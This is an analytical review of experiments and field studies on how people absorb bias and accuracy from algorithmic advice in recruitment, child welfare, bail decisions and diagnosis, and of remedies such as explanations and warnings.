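Suppose recruiters learn from a model to mark down career breaks and, after they stop using it, still reject an extra 13% of qualified applicants who have had one. That is about the size of the carry-over in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. If 40% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men have had a break, the recruiters would reject an extra 5.2% of the women and 1.3% of the men. The difference is almost four percentage points, and it would arise even if the recruiters never considered an applicant's sex.

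People might also learn a rule about the group itself. Glickman and Sharot tested this with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the people it depicted were white men. Fifty participants each made 100 choices about which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). The participants then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made another 100 choices.

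White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%, while women's share fell from 46% to 42%. Among 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead of managers, white men's share fell slightly, and the difference between the two groups' changes was significant (p = 0.02). The images were no longer on screen when people chose, so their effect carried over, though again over minutes. A better control group would have seen a balanced set of financial managers. Some participants may have guessed the experiment's purpose from the images of managers, and the abstract patterns would not have given the same clue.

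The rental-bid experiment found no carry-over, but its participants had seen ten predictions rather than 300 images, and prices vary for many reasons, which could hide a pattern.

Existing stereotypes might make some biases easier to absorb. In the experiments in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), people chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations. The researchers knew how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so they could measure stereotyping in both the recommendations and the choices. In a replication with 191 people, participants' bias was 46% as large as the bias in the recommendations when these reinforced stereotypes, but 29% as large when they reversed them. Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypes spread more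 effectively than challenges to them.

The mixing benchmark suggests a simpler explanation. Participants already stereotyped people when working alone, which adds to the bias in their choices in one condition and subtracts from it in the other. If their initial bias was about 14% as large as the bias in the advice, a copying share of 0.375 would produce both results (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.14 ≈ 0.46 and 0.375 − 0.625 × 0.14 ≈ 0.29). People may therefore have been equally open to both kinds of advice. The experiments measured choices only while the recommendations were visible, so they do not show which kind people would have remembered.

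### When people working alone are no longer a clean comparison

Carry-over creates a problem for measuring bias transfer. If people have already used the model, their unaided decisions may contain some of its bias.

Suppose recruiters start with no gap and receive a model with a gap of −10 points. They gradually adopt 40% of its bias, so their gap when working alone becomes −4. When they use the model, they also copy it on half of all cases, which gives a hybrid gap of 0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × −4 = −7. A researcher who first measures the gap at this stage would find −4 without advice and −7 with it, and would attribute three points to the model, although it is responsible for all seven. The researcher would also estimate the copying share as 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, when the recruiters have taken on 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7, of the model's bias. The researcher might also conclude that the recruiters were prejudiced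 before they received the model.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, AI advice raised the error rate on misleading samples by 30 points, from 7% among people who had not yet seen the AI to 37% among people who started with it. The people who started with the AI still had an error rate of 33% once the advice was removed, so comparing their results with and without advice would put the increase at only four points.

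Recording a first judgement before each recommendation does not solve the problem. As people learn a model's tendencies, their first judgements come to agree with it, so they have less reason to change their answers. In the face experiment, a count of changed answers would have missed the growing bias in the first answers. Learned bias can also carry over when the same people use several models in turn. In the experiment with moving dots, the noisy algorithm came directly after the biased one in two of the three possible orders, so this could have affected its results. There is little sign that it did, since people's bias was about the same with the noisy algorithm as with the accurate one.

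Accuracy that people carry over from a model distorts measurements in the same way. People who have learned from a good model perform better without it, so its advice seems less useful than it has been.

The problem may also reach future models if employers train them on recruiters' recent decisions. Even decisions made without advice could contain errors that recruiters learned from the old model. Glickman and Sharot warn of a snowball effect in which people and AI systems keep increasing each other's bias. Their face experiment followed bias from people to a model and then to new people. They did not train another model on the second group's answers, so whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink is still untested.

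## Evidence from working organisations

Organisations that already use a model can provide data on years of decisions with real consequences. But they rarely assign its advice at random, and they often cannot find out which decisions were right.

### Recruiters who could skip the list

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Kaya and Bogers, analyses 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, the Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Before the search, a recommender system lists 100 candidates. Recruiters looked at this list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for the other 21,695. The software hides candidates' names, photographs and gender.

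The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means men were selected at a higher rate. The rates are shares of all available CVs, whether or not the person was qualified for the vacancy. For the AI alone, the table uses the same number of top picks as the recruiter contacted.

| Women's rate divided by men's | AI alone | Recruiters who skipped the list | Recruiters who looked at the list |
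|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates whose summary the recruiter saw | – | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Candidates whose CV the recruiter opened | – | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Candidates selected | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Together, the AI and recruiters came closer to parity, with a ratio of 0.85, than either the AI (0.70) or the recruiters (0.81) alone. If recruiters had copied the AI on a fixed share of cases, the combined ratio would lie between those two figures. When recruiters chose from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.79, closer to parity than the AI's own ranking. When they went on to search for themselves, it was 0.88, better than the 0.81 of recruiters who had skipped the list. The overall ratio implies that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list.

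Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list inspired or influenced the later searches. Or the list may already have supplied the most obvious candidates, who were more often men, leaving recruiters to look for less obvious ones. Recruiters may also have aimed for a balanced selection, but they would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV.

The main weakness is that recruiters chose when to look at the AI's list, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they did not look. For the full lists of 100, the ratio was 0.66 where recruiters looked and, by the same calculation, about 0.61 where they did not. Recruiters had no influence on these lists, so the vacancies themselves must have differed. The differences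 of 0.03 and 0.05 are about as large as the advantage of recruiters who looked over those who did not, so the kind of vacancy could account for the whole advantage.

Even the size of that advantage is unclear. The paper's text reports a significant difference of 0.063, but the figures in its table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. The difference between the later searches (0.876) and the recruiters who skipped the list (0.813) is 0.063, so the significance test may belong to that comparison.

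The published breakdown by occupation combines vacancies with and without the list, so it cannot show the list's effect separately. It does show that different numbers of men and women in each occupation cannot explain the whole gap. Recruiters contacted women at 0.59 times the men's rate among people whose CVs fitted electricians' jobs, and at 0.87 times among those whose CVs fitted nursing and midwifery jobs.

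The study provides little evidence about accuracy. About 15% of the people contacted replied positively, and vacancies with more equal selections had very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.07). Greater equality thus didn't appear to reduce positive replies, but this doesn't show whether the list helped recruiters find better candidates.

### Child welfare calls in Pennsylvania

Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

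In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared decisions before and after the score was introduced. Workers investigated about 45% of all cases in both periods, but with the score they investigated 71% of cases in the highest-risk category, up from 58%.

A software fault also meant workers sometimes saw the wrong score. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others, so they were not simply copying the score. Workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, and may have judged these cases well without realising that the score was wrong. After the score was introduced, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

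A later study compared these decisions with what the tool would have done alone. After the county supplied better data, the researchers repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected percentages of children selected for investigation.

| | Black children | White children | Gap, in points |
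|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Tool alone | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity by almost 11 points, from 17.9 for the tool alone to 7.1. But the workers' own gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so it hardly changed. The copying share calculated from these gaps is (7.1 − 7.8) ÷ (17.9 − 7.8), or about −0.07, which suggests that almost none of the tool's larger gap passed into their decisions. This comparison over time has no control group, so some other change in the county could have hidden an effect.

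The tool-only figures are also hypothetical. They assume that every child in the high-risk category would be investigated. That category contains 58% of all children, more than workers investigated. A stricter rule that covered only the cases needing a supervisor's approval would select 26% of children, with a gap of 11.7 points. If the tool selected about as many children as workers investigated, the gap would probably be between 11.7 and 17.9 points, well above the workers' gap.

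The correction reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and workers with the tool for 50.4%. The finding on racial gaps still held. A gap in investigations is not necessarily unjust, because the two groups may have had different needs and an investigation can either protect a child or put a family through a needless ordeal.

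### A trial in which teams hardly followed the score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's predicted risk of removal to foster care. The model that produced the score did not use race or ethnicity.

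Access to the score did not change how many families the teams investigated, but the children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068) and scored lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect (p = 0.046).

Yet the teams were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as children with high ones, whether or not they could see the scores. Responsiveness was therefore close to zero on average, and the mixing benchmark would predict no benefit. Notes from the meetings suggest that the scores helped by summarising each family's history, which left the teams more attention for the new allegation and for what had changed at home. If this is right, advice can make people more accurate even when they do not follow it, and a measure of copying would miss the improvement.

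The score may also have narrowed a racial gap. Among children with below-median risk, teams investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children when they didn't have the score, and at similar rates when they did. This is consistent with Gillis and colleagues' argument that a group-blind average leaves beliefs about groups unchanged, because a low score for a particular child is evidence about that child and can correct an exaggerated fear whatever the child's race.

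But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. A 60-point difference is also surprisingly large in a county that investigates about 30% of reports, so chance has probably inflated it. Across all risk levels, the score reduced investigations of Black children by 13 points, though this estimate is imprecise.

Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by roughly 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how their statistical software calculated it.

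### A risk score for some arrests but not others

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave a judge a pretrial risk score only when the case number was even. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the county turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

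*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data. The percentages below, calculated from the two papers' published counts, show how often the judge required cash bail.

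| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: no cash bail | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Recommendation: cash bail | 43.3 | 51.6 |
| Non-white men | 28.7 | 29.9 |
| White men | 24.1 | 26.6 |
| All men | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| All women | 20.9 | 16.2 |

When the judge could see the score's recommendation, cash bail was about 40 percentage points more common if the score recommended it than if it did not. The difference was 28 points when the judge could not see the recommendation, so seeing it added only about 12 points. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% when it was shown.

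Imai and colleagues found no significant effect on racial differences among men. In the raw figures, the gap between non-white and white men narrowed from about 4.5 points to just over 3. The standard error of that change is about 4.6 points, so the true effect could be anything from a narrowing of ten points to a widening of almost eight. Bias would also have been hard to detect because the judge responded little to the score. If the score had recommended cash bail 20 points more often for non-white men, and each such recommendation had raised the chance of cash bail by 12 points, the gap in decisions would have grown by only 2.4 points. The result is therefore compatible both with no transfer of bias and with the amount that steady, light use of the score would produce.

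The gap between men and women grew from about 5 to 12 points because the judge became more lenient with women and slightly stricter with men. This raw change is only about 1.5 standard errors. In a more detailed model, the widening was significant for some types of case, but the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial evaluated only one judge. That judge also decided cases both with and without the score, and could have applied what they learned from the scored cases to the unscored ones. Imai and colleagues found no sign of this, but in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with how people change after repeated exposure.

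A later trial tested the same score in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests. When the recommendation was release without cash bail, judges granted it in 20% of cases if they could not see the score and 28% if they could. When the recommendation was stricter, they still released people without cash bail in 15% of cases if they could not see the score and 16% if they could. Judges in Utah were generally harsher than the score, whereas the judge in Wisconsin was generally more lenient. Following the score more closely would therefore mean less cash bail in Utah and more in Wisconsin.

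### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is harder to tell whether the score made the Wisconsin judge more accurate. The court can see whether someone released without bail commits a new crime, but it can't see what someone required to post bail would have done without that requirement. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes, or labels, they can observe.

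Random assignment partly solves it. Suppose the judge makes an error by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have committed one anyway. The second kind of error is invisible. But its rate equals the share of all arrested people who would commit no crime if released, minus the share whom the judge releases and who commit none. The first of these shares is unknown, but it should be the same with and without the score because chance decided which cases had one. It therefore cancels out of the comparison:

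change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not offend

In Wisconsin, the judge released people who went on to commit a new crime in 22.4% of all cases without the score and 21.3% with it. The judge released people who committed no new crime in 52.4% of all cases without the score and 53.1% with it. The error rate therefore fell by just under two percentage points, with a standard error of nearly four. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the judge's accuracy, whether they measured new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates.

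The score alone is harder to evaluate because no judge in the trial had to follow it. If it recommended releasing ten people from whom the judge required bail, anywhere from none to all ten might have committed crimes if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, particularly for non-white arrestees. They found a similar excess when they gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model from 2024.

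Selective labels can also create a gap between groups in the data. Suppose 20% of children in each of two groups need foster care, but workers investigate 50% of one group and 40% of the other, choosing at random. If investigators recognise every child in need, records will show placements for 10% of the first group and 8% of the second. A model trained on those records would predict a higher risk for the first group. A decision not to investigate a child in need would also look correct in those records unless someone reported the child again.

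The Colorado trial avoided much of this problem by using hospital records, which existed whether or not a team had investigated the family. Jobindex has replies only from the candidates its recruiters contacted, so it cannot know how the others would have responded.

An organisation knows nearly everyone's group and the decision made about them, but it knows the correct answer only for some. Workplace studies can therefore often measure gaps in selection rates more reliably than accuracy. This makes it difficult to compare how bias and accuracy pass from machine recommendations into human decisions outside the laboratory.

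### The overseer in European law

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the mistakes of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education and criminal justice. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use the systems must appoint overseers with the necessary skills.

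These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the rule on awareness will achieve much. It places the duty on providers, although automation bias also depends on conditions in the organisation that uses the system. The rule will also be hard to enforce. Proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision was, and selective labels may prevent a court or an employer from ever finding out.

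Knowing about over-reliance also would not stop people from overriding recommendations unequally, as happened across Kentucky. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that even a specific warning about discrimination may not be enough.

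## Explanations, warnings and other changes to how advice is given

An organisation that cannot fix a biased model can still change how it presents the model's advice. It might explain each recommendation, show users the model's bias, warn them about mistakes or reword the advice. A good remedy would reduce bias transfer without affecting accuracy transfer.

Making people more sceptical of all advice reduces how much of the model's bias and accuracy passes into their decisions. In the earlier example, a model with a gap of −10 points and a recruiter with a responsiveness of 0.5 produce a hybrid gap of −5 points. If a warning lowers responsiveness to 0.3, the gap shrinks to −3 points, but a ten-point improvement in the model's true positive rate raises the recruiter's by three points instead of five. To reduce the gap with less loss of accuracy, a remedy has to help people tell wrong advice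 from right, or lead them to resist advice mainly in the cases that create the gap.

### Heatmaps for a biased diagnosis

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

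Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI advice, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

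Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without advice. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by only 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They also had little effect on accuracy transfer. Clinicians did 14.2 points worse with the biased model than with the standard one when they had no heatmap, and 13.5 points worse when they had one. Michigan Engineering shows the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway, even though the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs.

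The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, but this does not prove that bad advice is more persuasive. Good advice could correct only the 27% of judgements that clinicians would have got wrong, while bad advice could introduce errors into the other 73%. Clinicians saw the cases without advice first, as The Hospitalist reports, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes from the baseline. Neither is likely to have affected the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps.

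"Bias" here means a systematic error, and the main results give accuracy for all patients together. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 should produce a gap between older and younger patients, but the experiment does not show how much of that gap heatmaps would remove.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, though the last increase was not significant.

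### Explanations that move the errors

Clinicians have to work out what the highlighted area of a heatmap implies, whereas highlighted words are easier to interpret. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) used highlighted words to test whether people would notice and correct gender bias. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher, as in two of Peng and colleagues' tasks.

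The researchers trained one AI to use gendered words and another to use words relevant to the job. Both gave the same recommendations, with errors that followed stereotypes, such as classifying women professors as teachers. Participants saw these recommendations either with one AI's most predictive words highlighted as an explanation or with no highlighting. Because the recommendations were identical, any difference in decisions had to come from the explanations or from chance.

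Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither kind of explanation made people better at overriding wrong recommendations while keeping correct ones. The explanations did change which recommendations people overrode. Those who saw gendered words highlighted classified more women as professors, whether or not they were, and the differences between error rates for men and women shrank. Those who saw job-related words highlighted classified more men as professors, including some who were teachers, and the differences grew. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation with gendered words highlighted than with job-related ones.

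An invented example shows how a gap can change this much while accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI classifies 100 women professors, 100 men professors, 100 women teachers and 100 men teachers. It is right about 70 of the women professors, 90 of the men professors, 90 of the women teachers and 70 of the men teachers. People override some of its recommendations without knowing which are wrong.

| | Even overriding | Mostly against the stereotype | Mostly with the stereotype |
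|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of "teacher" for women and "professor" for men | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Overrides of "professor" for women and "teacher" for men | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Women professors recognised | 66% | 71% | 61% |
| Men professors recognised | 82% | 77% | 87% |
| Gap, in points | −16 | −6 | −26 |

Overriding recommendations against the gender stereotype benefits some women professors by correcting their label, but it mislabels a larger number of women teachers as professors. It also mislabels some men professors whose recommended label was correct.

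Bias transfer is the same in all three columns. People are 80 percentage points more likely to call someone a professor when the AI does, for both women and men, so the AI's own 20-point gap accounts for 16 points of the gap in their decisions. The gap is smaller in the second column because people there are generally more willing to call women professors, which offsets the AI's bias. If the AI recognised 80% of the professors of each sex, the same willingness would create a 10-point gap in favour of women.

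Schoeffer and colleagues also found that people overrode more recommendations when they thought the AI was unfair, but were no better at choosing which ones to override. Whether an AI uses gendered words is a poor guide to the fairness of its recommendations. An employer could therefore make users more accepting of a biased model by leaving gendered words out of its explanations.

### A protected feature or a proxy for it

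Many models are not given an applicant's sex but use something correlated with it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared this situation with direct use of gender in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using real loan records with invented details added. For some participants, the profiles and the AI's inputs included the applicant's gender. For the rest, they included the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

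The 350 participants each judged ten applicants, then learned something about the AI's bias and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the AI predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues divided women's acceptance rate by men's. The AI's ratio was about 0.67, and equal acceptance rates would give a ratio of 1. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

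All participants learned about the AI's bias before the second set. Some participants who saw universities also learned which were women's colleges. In the table, the first two rows compare people with and without charts in the first set. The other rows compare the second set with the first among people who had charts. An asterisk marks a change the researchers counted as significant.

| Change | Women accepted, in points | Men accepted, in points | Ratio | Accuracy, in points |
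|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart showing gender | −13* | −4 | −0.13* | +4* |
| Chart showing university | −7* | 0 | −0.10* | +2* |
| Chart showing gender, then bias disclosed | +8* | +2 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Chart showing university, then bias disclosed | +7* | 0 | +0.10* | −2* |
| Chart showing university, then bias and women's colleges disclosed | +10* | −3 | +0.16* | −2* |

The charts made decisions less equal in both situations. When they showed that gender counted against women, people rated the AI's fairness about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, yet followed its bias more. When the charts showed only the university, fairness ratings did not change significantly. Without a chart, some participants judged colleges by whether they had heard of them. Some who saw a chart adopted the AI's view and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college.

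Wang and colleagues' rental experiment had a similar result, as Goyal and colleagues note: explanations led people to make less fair decisions.

Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how accuracy was measured. Goyal and colleagues assigned genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time, and they estimated each applicant's chance of repayment partly from those rates. Rejecting a typical woman was therefore more likely to count as correct than accepting her, so less equal decisions could score as more accurate. Rejecting 13% more of the women at random would raise measured accuracy by about one point, a quarter of the reported gain.

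Disclosing the bias to people who had charts roughly cancelled the charts' effects. People given both did not differ significantly, in accuracy or in the ratio, from people given neither. Explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, and disclosures less, without helping them benefit from its accuracy while rejecting its bias.

Without charts, disclosure had no significant effect on the ratio. Goyal and colleagues infer that disclosures need explanations to work, but the evidence is weak. For people who saw gender, the estimated improvement was 0.09 with or without a chart. For people who learned which universities were women's colleges, it was 0.16 with a chart and 0.06 without one, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. The second set also always came after the first, so practice could explain some of the change.

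Goyal and colleagues also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI, so a participant who declined to endorse a biased rejection could still count as having accepted it. No participants judged applicants without an AI. The results therefore show how the remedies changed decisions, but not what share of the AI's gap participants adopted.

### A display of the model's bias

A designer could display bias directly instead of leaving people to infer it from a chart of features. In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, a graph beside each recommendation showed the size and direction of an AI's supposed ethnic bias. The same 48 people made decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI and the graph, in varying order.

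Daish and colleagues report that the display made decisions fairer. They measured the absolute difference between each person's accuracy for white and Black candidates, and between their accuracy for men and women. But people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the display, and an absolute difference tends to be larger by chance when it is calculated from fewer decisions.

Someone who decides eight cases sees four white and four Black candidates. Getting three of one group right and two of the other produces a 25-point gap in accuracy. For a person who is right 60% of the time for both groups, the standard deviation of the gap is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 4), or about 35 points, and the average size of the gap is about 0.8 times that. The last row of the table repeats this calculation for each condition.

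| | Alone | With AI | With AI and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 28 | 20 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but these figures suggest that they did. The gaps by sex shrank about as much as the gaps by race, although the display concerned only ethnic bias. This would be odd if the display caused the change, but averaging over more decisions would be expected to shrink both gaps.

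The other reported benefit may have a similar cause. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the display. But half the candidates had reoffended, so if people were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of their denials must have been correct. The average was probably only 45% because anyone who denied nobody parole scored zero, which is more likely in 8 decisions than in 32.

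The experiment measures people's responsiveness to the AI unusually cleanly, because the AI recommended denial equally often for every kind of candidate. People agreed with it 58.9% of the time without the display and 56.6% with it. They were thus more likely to deny parole when the AI recommended denial than when it didn't, by about 18 percentage points without the display and 13 with it. The decrease was not significant (p = 0.305).

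Because of that balance, the advice could pass on neither accuracy nor bias, so the study cannot show that people would correct a biased model. They would also need to read the display correctly, and participants identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Participants rated the tool's usability 65 out of 100 with the display and 73 without it.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

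A warning doesn't require a graph and could be used with any model. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on the tissue-sample task from their carry-over experiments, in which an AI always mislabels one kind of sample.

In the first experiment, each of 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and may be biased. The table gives the percentage of misleading samples that people got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

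| Experiment | Information | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29 | 19 |
| First | 80% correct | 20 | 13 |
| First | 20% wrong | 13 | 7 |
| Second | None | 30 | 28 |
| Second | General warning | 17 | 14 |
| Third | None | 35 | 24 |
| Third | General warning | 32 | 15 |
| Third | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4 | 6 |

Telling people about errors lowered their own error rate by about 11 points while they had the AI and 12 points afterwards, averaged over the three experiments. The effect while they had the AI varied a lot and almost disappeared in the third experiment, whereas the later effect stayed between 9 and 14 points. Warned people who had used the AI still made more of these errors than people who had never used it.

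The individual results are less secure than the average. In the third experiment, unwarned people did significantly worse than people without an AI, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning reduced carry-over, but warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly. The first experiment also does not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", since those two groups never differed significantly.

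A warning could also reduce the benefit of correct advice, but in most of these experiments there was little benefit to lose, because people made few mistakes on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. The exception was one kind of sample in the third experiment, which people without an AI got wrong 13% of the time. With the AI's correct advice, warned people got it wrong 5% of the time and unwarned people 3%. The warning therefore seems to have preserved most of the benefit, although the difference between an 8-point and a 10-point reduction in errors is too small to measure well here.

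This is the most encouraging evidence for any of these remedies, but the task makes warnings more likely to work. Someone who doubts the AI can look again and see which colour covers more of the sample, while a recruiter who doubts a model's low rating of a woman has no such check. In the first two experiments, warnings did not significantly reduce people's tendency to carry the AI's error over to samples with equal amounts of both colours, which had no right answer.

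General warnings could also make people distrust a good model. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias. They also cite work by Vered and colleagues in which people followed incorrect recommendations despite a warning. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed the AI with a warning about discrimination as much as the one without. Taking an implicit association test, which draws attention to people's own bias, did not significantly change how Wilson and colleagues' participants responded to advice.

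None of the tissue-sample experiments involved a gap between social groups. Participants also made their judgements without the AI minutes after the warning, so it is unknown whether people would still heed the warning after weeks of using the same system.

### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of advice may matter more than a message that accompanies it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to decide whether to call for medical help or the police in mental-health emergencies. Some received advice from a biased AI, either as a recommendation of what to do or as a flag that described the risk without recommending a response.

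Participants showed no bias without advice. Both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when they received the biased recommendations, but their decisions remained unbiased when they received the flags.

The result suggests that describing a risk, rather than telling people what to do about it, can keep a model's bias out of their decisions. One explanation is that a description leads people to think for themselves about how to respond. Another is that people give descriptions less weight than instructions, in which case they would also benefit less from an accurate model. The finding about whom participants sent the police to doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing this would require repeating the comparison of wordings with a model whose advice improves decisions, in emergencies where the right response is known.

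Accuracy can certainly suffer when advice becomes less prominent, as it did when Groh and colleagues moved the button for adopting the AI's diagnosis.

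## Experimental designs that separate bias from accuracy

Comparing two trained models, as Peng and colleagues did, changes the accuracy of the advice, the gap between groups and the kind of mistakes all at once. The comparison is clearer when researchers can set the accuracy and the gap separately.

### A crossed design

In most experiments, researchers know who is qualified, so they can write the recommendations themselves instead of training a model. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports such an experiment, with three simulated models that were equally accurate but had different true positive and true negative rates. Novices improved with advice but remained less accurate than the AI, while highly proficient users could generally tell when to follow it. Researchers can use the same method to build a gap between groups into the recommendations.

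In the design below, four groups of recruiters judge the same applications. Half the applications are from women and half from men, with equal numbers of qualified women and men. Each group sees the advice of one simulated model. The results in the last two columns are invented.

| Model | Qualified women recommended | Qualified men recommended | Qualified women selected | Qualified men selected |
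|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, no gap | 70% | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Weaker, biased | 60% | 80% | 69% | 81% |
| Stronger, no gap | 85% | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Stronger, biased | 75% | 95% | 73% | 87% |

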